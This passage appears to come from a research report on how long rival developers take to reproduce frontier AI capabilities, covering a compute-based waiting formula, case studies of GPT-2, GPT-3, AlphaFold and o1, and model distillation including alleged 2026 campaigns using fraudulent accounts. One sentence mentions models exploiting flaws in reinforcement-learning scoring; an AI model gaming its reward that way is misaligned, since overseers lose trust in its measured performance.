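| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.52 years | 0.43 years |

The estimates of *e* differ 20-fold, but the waits they imply differ only about 3-fold. If compute is the follower's only constraint, a forecaster can say the wait is probably between six months and two years without knowing which estimate is right.

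### What the formula leaves out

Compute is usually not the follower's only constraint. Training also takes time. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the median training time of notable models was 347 hours in 2023 and 1,572 hours, or about nine weeks, in 2025. A follower that learns what to do only when the leader releases its model cannot match that model until it finishes its own training run, however good its algorithms are.

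The final run is also only part of the cost. Developers first try many ideas, most of which fail or turn out not to matter. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas work in small models but stop working in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that others may look unimpressive until someone tries them at great expense. A follower that can afford only one final run therefore can't expect it to succeed.

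Data may matter more than algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small-scale experiments comparing the model designs and public datasets of 2019 with recent ones. Better data accounted for most of the gain from pre-training. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer ones draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate model to pick out the most useful pages. Anyone can use these datasets, so this kind of progress helps followers.

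Reinforcement learning is harder to imitate because the material is mostly private. A model needs environments to practise in, such as a simulated office program or a set of coding problems, with an automatic way to score its attempts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Someone who had matched GPT-4o's pre-training would still have lacked the later training that produced those gains. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including these environments.

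Reproducing a training run also takes know-how that nobody has written down. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found it almost impossible to train larger Transformers with SGD, a simple algorithm for adjusting weights, if the model processed more than 128 examples at a time. Researchers had long believed that SGD was worse than its main rival for this purpose, until another group found settings that nearly closed the gap. A developer that has already found such settings can save months over one that has to search for them.

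A larger *k* can account for secrecy in the formula. If a leader's unpublished methods make it three times as efficient as the follower, then a tenfold difference in budget works like a thirtyfold one. At *e* = 3, the wait rises from 1.6 years to 2.4. Differences of this size are quite plausible. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, though DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Within one company, models near the top of the range were about 40 times as efficient as those near the bottom, even after adjusting for release date, so a company that knows a good method doesn't always get a good result.

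Some of the missing factors shorten the time before others can reproduce a capability. Engineers who change employers take their know-how with them, and Pilz and colleagues thought this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread between frontier developers once those developers stopped publishing. Companies also spend more on a method when they know a rival has made it work. An academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, knowing only the outline of its design.

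A forecaster who adds these factors to an estimate like MIRI's may count some of them twice. The models in its data came from real followers, who had hired rivals' staff, read their papers and seen what their models could do. So a rate of 16 a year already includes some of that help and some of the delays.

### Whether imitation and talent can close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) argues that know-how doesn't spread easily enough to let a poor developer avoid waiting for cheaper compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A new idea narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one, and the author doubts that many do.

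Poorer companies have good researchers and strong reasons to save compute, and DeepSeek has invented several efficient methods. But richer companies can test more ideas, because developers use most of their compute for experiments. They also pay junior research scientists more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

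Imitating the leaders doesn't let poorer companies catch up either, according to Epoch AI. Even if they understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, they would need perhaps three months to train their own, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from others. Ideas and staff also move in both directions, since a frontier developer can read DeepSeek's papers and hire its engineers. The author thinks distillation helps more, and might narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

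The figures on experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. A company that learns a lot from its rivals might still spend heavily on experiments, to work out details they didn't publish or to get ahead of them. The tenfold gap is also in total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving customers. A company with few customers can put a larger share of its compute into training. Epoch found that the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models had grown, but not dramatically.

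The best counterexample is probably DeepSeek-R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Mertens and colleagues also found differences in efficiency big enough to cancel a tenfold gap in compute in individual cases. But they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without a great deal of it. The Epoch essay doesn't rule out a poorer company catching up through another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

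On balance, the argument holds for the frontier, where a poorer developer would have to be more efficient than its rivals year after year. It doesn't rule out matching a particular model later. By the formula, a developer with a tenth of the budget would still have the same capability after a wait of between six months and two years. The wait could grow for later models if, as Epoch expects, frontier companies increasingly use their own best models to speed up their research. That would increase their private lead in efficiency, making the effective gap larger than tenfold even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

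## How long reproduction has taken: GPT-2, GPT-3, AlphaFold and o1

The waiting-time formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of the original budget should match a model after six months to two years. Four well-documented cases roughly fit this prediction. Other developers reproduced GPT-2 after about six months, GPT-3 after seven months to two years, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 after four months, and they came close to AlphaFold 2 after about seven months. But the cost of compute explains less of these waits than the formula implies, because some developers could have paid for the training long before they started, while some got their compute for free.

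### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it was worried about misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019.

By then people could download a substitute. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted the code of an existing model called Grover and kept most of its settings.

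Google provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that OpenAI's own run had cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The students therefore reproduced the model for about what the original had cost, without waiting for training to get cheaper.

The students' main difficulty was the data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but said little in its paper about how it cleaned them. The students collected the links again, extracted the text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and several attempts to ask were unsuccessful. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. Another attempt ran into trouble with Google's chips and software. *Replicating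 GPT2–1.5B* calls their documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare".

Training a model as good as GPT-2 is now cheap. In 2024 Karpathy did it in 24 hours for $672 with llm.c, a training program he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By January 2026 his newer program, nanochat, took 3.04 hours and about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

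That is slower than 4.2-fold a year, the rate used in the formula with the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress in the table above. One possible reason is that GPT-2 is small by current standards, and Gundlach and colleagues think that algorithms have improved less for small training runs. Progress was also uneven. Training time fell eightfold between Karpathy's two runs, which were less than two years apart. Both runs used eight H100 chips, so better methods and data must account for nearly all of that fall.

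### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon offered the model through an API, but it kept the weights and its training software private. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3 itself. Seven of them were similar to GPT-3 in design and at least as capable, and the other two were clearly weaker. (These are not the same nine models that he found had come out of incremental research before OPT-175B.)

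How long others took to match GPT-3 depends on which dates one counts from and to, because developers often finish a model long before they announce it. Cottier's best guess, made with little confidence, is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model with 280 billion weights, in December 2020 and published it a year later.

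| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 published (May 2020) | Gopher trained (December 2020) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 published | HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, announced (2021) | About 12 months |
| GPT-3 trained (probably October 2019) | Gopher trained | About 14 months |
| GPT-3 published | Gopher published (December 2021) | About 19 months |
| GPT-3 published | OPT-175B published (May 2022) | 23 months |

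The 14-month figure is the closest to this report's definition of reproduction lag, which is the time from the first model with a capability to the first model by another developer that matches it. Someone outside the companies watching for a model like GPT-3 would have seen one after a year and learned about Gopher seven months later.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model. Cottier thinks they had not built one sooner because they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier guessed that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. If that is right, the lag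 would have been longer had OpenAI kept GPT-3 secret.

#### OPT-175B

Cottier estimated that the final training run of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, cost $1.7 million in compute, compared with $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) for GPT-3's. His central estimate for GPT-3 is well above the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues give. Including experiments and failed attempts, he estimated totals of $6 million for OPT-175B and $49 million for GPT-3. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI.

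Newer hardware accounts for much of the saving. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which is up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Meta's engineers also had Megatron-LM, free software from Nvidia for spreading a training run across many chips. OpenAI had not published the equivalent software for GPT-3, so Nvidia's researchers had to work out much of this themselves, and other developers could then use the result. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models makes it easier to build a model that its developer keeps private.

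The run was still difficult. Meta trained the model on 992 A100s and published the team's daily logbook. In its paper on the model, Meta reported at least 35 manual restarts over about two months because of hardware failures, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved version and lower the learning rate. Without interruptions, the run would have taken about 33 days. A follower with fewer spare machines or less experienced engineers would have lost more time.

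Even so, Cottier estimated that the whole project took only 78 days, up to the end of training. Meta then took about four months to publish, in May 2022, so the project must have started around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Part of that wait was useful, because chips and software improved in the meantime. But a company of Meta's size could have afforded the training run at its original price, so Meta was probably not trying to reproduce GPT-3 for most of the 23 months.

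Meta gave the full OPT-175B weights only to researchers who applied for them, and Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible. The core teams he had figures for totalled 73 people, so OPT-175B probably gave a GPT-3-like model to many more people than had ever helped train one. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed within months. French research agencies had provided €3 million for its training on a public supercomputer. But BLOOM was no stronger than GPT-3, and in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3 came out, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better.

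#### Whether EleutherAI could have done it

EleutherAI, the other group that explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3, began in July 2020 as an online chat group, mostly of programmers and hobbyists. In October it reported that it had tried out models with up to 100 billion weights, but the largest it had fully trained had 1.3 billion. Google was lending the group chips under the same programme that had helped the Brown students. According to VentureBeat, the group concluded that these chips would not be enough for a model on the scale of GPT-3.

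The group then made a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company. EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would supply the chips for a GPT-3-scale model and that no money would change hands. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", publish the weights and make a smaller version that was easier to run. CoreWeave also got to test its hardware. The deal led to GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, which had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

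Cottier counts this as a failed replication. But EleutherAI may have been able to train a full-size model and chosen not to, in which case its record is weak evidence of how hard reproduction was. Its members were volunteers who followed their interests, and Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, admit that people who were initially enthusiastic about a project often drifted away or delivered their work late.

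The hardware argues against this for the period up to early 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report training on 96 A100s, each of which performed 117 trillion operations per second. At that speed, GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ operations would have taken about ten months without a single interruption, and Meta had ten times as many chips. EleutherAI was short of compute even for the smaller model. It could not afford to search for good settings, so it estimated the learning rate from those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of other sizes. When the team found a mistake in its code, training was too far along to start again. (Small experiments later suggested that the mistake made no difference.)

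Sid Black, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. Black later estimated a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary talent. Cottier thought this was overconfident because the group had never faced the problems of a full-size run, but he still gave it a more than 20% chance of succeeding with enough compute.

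The objection is stronger for the following months. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. On that basis Cottier estimated that a model with only 15 billion weights, trained on about a trillion tokens, could match GPT-3, and by December 2022 he thought EleutherAI could probably train one. But by then OPT-175B and BLOOM were available, so EleutherAI, which had lacked the chips when it most wanted to replicate GPT-3, had much less reason to try. The group says it broadened its focus as public access to large models improved.

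### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. At the end of 2020, it won by a wide margin in CASP14, a competition in which research groups predict structures that are not yet public. DeepMind at first described the model's design only in outline.

An academic team led from the University of Washington built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins, used attention (the mechanism at the heart of Transformers) and predicted the structure directly. The team did not know AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, what DeepMind had trained it to minimise, or its other training methods.

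RoseTTAFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On the CASP14 proteins, it scored about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read these scores off a chart, so they are approximate. The team trained RoseTTAFold on 64 V100 chips for four weeks, or about 43,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $130,000 at $3 an hour, a typical cloud price at the time. Epoch estimates that this was roughly half the compute DeepMind used, though it had to guess how efficiently the chips ran. The team evidently wasn't limited much by compute, and the remaining gap in accuracy probably came mostly from design details the team hadn't guessed.

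DeepMind published its full AlphaFold 2 paper on 15 July 2021, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, and released the program's code and weights. Biologists could now copy AlphaFold 2, the better of the two programs, but they could not retrain it because DeepMind had not released the training code. OpenFold, a project that EleutherAI members contributed to, later rebuilt the training code, which let other researchers train and modify their own versions.

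DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. It published the paper in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Researchers could use the program only through a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial use. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the results, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

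Other developers built similar models without waiting for DeepMind to release AlphaFold 3's code. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November. Both models came close to AlphaFold 3 on some kinds of prediction. Their developers had an easier task than the RoseTTAFold team, because the *Nature* paper described the method in detail. DeepMind released the code, also in November, but gave the weights only to academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially.

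By the end of 2024, AlphaFold 3's capability was spreading through both copying and reproduction, to partly different groups of people. Academics could apply for a copy of DeepMind's weights. Drug companies could not, but they could download Boltz-1, whose licence allows commercial use. DeepMind's restrictions determined who could copy its model but had little effect on who could get a similar one, because other groups had reproduced much of its capability and released their models for free.

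### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the weights or the method, and it showed users only a summary of the steps.

In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper explaining its method. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the full version of o1, which scored 75%. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 was not an entirely independent reproduction.

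The tenfold difference in training compute between R1 and o1 comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and its more speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. If OpenAI used a different base model, or used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, the true difference could be larger or smaller.

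Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence of how hard o1 was to reproduce, because on Epoch's assumptions nearly all the compute went into the base models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had finished in December 2024. It says V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million and the further training for R1 about $294,000. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. DeepSeek already had the expensive base model when it started on R1, and the method it had to add cost little to run once someone knew how. A developer without a strong base model would have had to train one first.

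The four-month figure may also be wrong. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lag longer. But Epoch's author heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had a working version of the method within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, but plausible for a company that already had a strong model and experience with reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so judging by public releases alone, it would have seemed to take five months.

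### What four selected cases can show

These cases are well known because someone succeeded. Companies that try to match a rival's model and give up rarely announce it, so nobody knows how many attempts have failed. A few shortfalls are known. For example, the Chinese model PanGu-alpha had up to 200 billion weights, but its developers apparently trained it on too little text for its size. Cottier could not tell whether they had run out of time or money or had hit a technical problem.

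The published times therefore describe the fastest follower, or the fastest one willing to announce its result. They are useful to a government that wants to know how soon any rival could have a capability, but they are a poor guide to when a particular company will have it, because that company may be much slower or may never succeed.

Secrecy biases the record the other way, by hiding some reproductions. For a year, nobody outside DeepMind and its circle could have counted Gopher as a match for GPT-3, because DeepMind had not announced it. If other companies have matched a rival's model and never said so, reproduction is faster than it looks. There is no good way to estimate which bias is larger.

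Public releases make it even harder to learn how long reproduction takes. Once people can download a model, or a good substitute, most have no reason to train another one. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in November 2019 removed the main reason to reproduce it, and OPT-175B and BLOOM did much the same for GPT-3. If few developers reproduce a model after its weights are public, that is not evidence that the model is hard to reproduce.

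A follower's desire for a capability can matter as much as its ability to build it. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. OpenAI deliberately wrote the GPT-3 paper in an unexciting way, and Google searches for the model stayed low for about six weeks, until people with early API access began posting examples of what it could do. The Brown students thought that an "overwhelming number" of people could have reproduced GPT-2, but most had no reason to spend $50,000 on it.

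The time a follower spends on the project itself is a better measure of its ability. Meta needed 78 days to build and train OPT-175B, and spent the rest of the 23 months on other things or on preparing to publish. By the time o1 came out, every large developer was watching its rivals closely and wanted to match them. Delays caused by lack of interest may therefore largely disappear for future models, and the wait will then depend mostly on what work followers still have to do. For example, DeepSeek already had a base model and needed only a method, while EleutherAI had the published method but needed about ten times as many chips.

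## Distillation: learning from another model's answers

A developer that lacks a rival's methods or data can partly make up for this through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The word now covers two methods, matching the teacher's probabilities and training on its written answers. Outsiders can usually use only the written answers.

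### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In their method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, the student learns to match the teacher's probability distribution. A language model computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

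*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher's scores are 6 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At 3, they are 64%, 24% and 12%. Ordinary training text would contain only "Canberra". The student learns more from each example when it trains on the teacher's probabilities, because they also show that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

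The student computes its own probabilities *q* at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

*L* = *α* · *T*² · Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) − (1 − *α*) · ln *r*

The sum measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero if they match exactly, and about 0.04 if the student gives the three cities 50%, 30% and 20%. The last term is the usual training loss, where *r* is the probability that the student gives to the correct token at a temperature of 1. The developer chooses *α*, between 0 and 1, to decide how much each part counts. The factor *T*² is there because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the first part slightly differently, but the difference is a constant that doesn't affect training.)

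This method needs the teacher's score for every possible token at every position. Anyone who holds the weights can compute these scores, but a service usually returns only the finished text. Some forms of the method would be even harder for outsiders to carry out. According to Epoch AI, for example, Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained itself, so the smaller models received as much training data as the larger one.

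### Training on written answers

Someone with only API access can send the teacher prompts, keep the good answers, and train the student to predict them one token at a time. Most people now call this distillation, though Epoch points out that it isn't distillation as Hinton and colleagues defined it, and Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data".

In November 2026 The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including several examples of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan described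 having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying for an expensive answer once and then reusing it.

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT and similar sources. Human raters found the imitations competitive with ChatGPT, but automatic tests showed they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks the training examples covered well. The imitations had ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and the style had misled the raters. The team concluded that developers of open models would do better to improve their base models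 than to imitate proprietary ones.

Since then, teacher models have begun to write out their reasoning. A worked solution to a maths problem shows the student model a method as well as an answer. According to an article in The Economist, which Mint republished in February 2026, American companies pay experts to write step-by-step solutions for their models to learn from, and a rival can get much of the benefit by asking the finished model to do the same tasks.

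### What smaller models learned from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek ran the best-known later experiment, using its own reasoning model, R1. It fine-tuned existing models of several sizes, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on about 800,000 written examples prepared with R1. Epoch puts the total at around 4 billion tokens. Epoch describes the method as matching probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on text.

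| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult American competition for school students, and MATH is a collection of mostly easier competition problems. The smallest student still scored 84% on MATH, but its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The largest student did well on all three tests. R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so this student is much smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than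 its teacher could match its broad capabilities.

Fine-tuning the students took very little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Training the largest student on one pass through 4 billion tokens would therefore take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for R1. But Alibaba says it had already trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion weights, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1 took.

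So distillation saved a great deal of compute for a developer that already had a good base model. If the base model's training is included, the largest student took about as much compute as its teacher. A follower can skip that training by downloading a base model, as DeepSeek did here, but then it depends on someone else to release one.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch found that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch finds the big difference between the two results suspicious and thinks neither is a good guide to a model's general ability.

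It therefore looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it can account for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

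Epoch's estimate that distillation reduces compute several-fold is tentative, because it isn't clear how much compute is saved by using fewer tokens or fewer weights. The saving could be much larger for someone who wants only one narrow skill. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

Reinforcement learning sets another limit on distillation. Developers use a teacher's answers mainly early in post-training, to show the model roughly how to approach a type of problem before reinforcement learning begins. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the big gains come from this later stage, where training on another model's text is harmful because the student needs to learn from its own attempts. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation. In Beren's view, the hard parts of reinforcement learning are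 building varied practice environments, scoring attempts reliably and stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and a teacher's answers solve none of these problems.

The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong rival model can grade the student's attempts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has written a textbook on post-training, disagrees. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Brand, Lambert recalls that the American start-up Thinking Machines used some 20 million to 40 million attempts in one final run. Paying for a closed frontier model to grade that many would be extremely expensive and slow, and the grades might not be any better than those from the developer's own model.

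The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says that a leading open dataset of reasoning examples still relies on QwQ-32B, a fairly old model, because researchers who tried stronger teachers did not get better students. Nobody knows why, but one possibility is that developers would also have to change earlier stages of the student's training to benefit from a stronger teacher. If older or open models can teach nearly as well, blocking access to the best closed models will slow followers less than one might expect.

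Developers are also starting to use a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answer and one or more teachers score each token. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects post-training to depend on this method more. It usually relies on the teachers' probabilities, so it suits developers that have the teachers' weights, whether they trained the teachers or downloaded them.

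### The allegations of 2026

After R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The next day, Google reported that it had disrupted attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

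Anthropic made more detailed allegations on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it was highly confident which company was behind each campaign and had traced some accounts to particular researchers. It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. SCSP, an American think-tank, collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October, but warned that nobody had independently verified them.

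The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model could learn. Epoch follows Lambert in assuming that one exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, which gives the rough totals in this table.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | 34 billion |
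| MiniMax | more than 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | 288 billion |

The models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4 billion tokens, so three of these totals would be large enough to matter. Lambert thinks the amount of data MiniMax allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's total is smaller. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks there were too few to have had much effect. DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies' models.

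In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made the accusations official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. They also thought that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

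The agencies called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek allegedly obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek gave that figure only for V3's final training run. Buying the answers might not have added much. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output in 2025, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. The complaint makes more sense if the agencies meant what American companies spent to build the teacher models.

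The agencies' timeline is also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so.

Their other prominent claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to train Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar claim in July. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

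### Replies from China and from Moonshot

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and accused the United States of "double standards". It said distillation was common, including among American companies, and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* reports that in July Beijing had accused American developers of training their models on Chinese examples.

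American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, and Sequoia describes this as a legal way to learn from a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. It is less clear whether breaking those terms is illegal. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance professional points out that neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

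Moonshot denied the claim about K3 before the agencies repeated it. Its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, told Chinese media in July that K3's performance came from the company's own work, including a new training algorithm that he said halved the cost of reaching a given performance. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude* summarises his remarks in Chinese. Even if he is right about the algorithm, Moonshot could have used it together with distillation.

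Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation political and noted the lack of evidence. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3, and Lambert also thinks it probably had no effect. But the dates don't rule out a contribution from older Claude models, several of which the agencies also listed.

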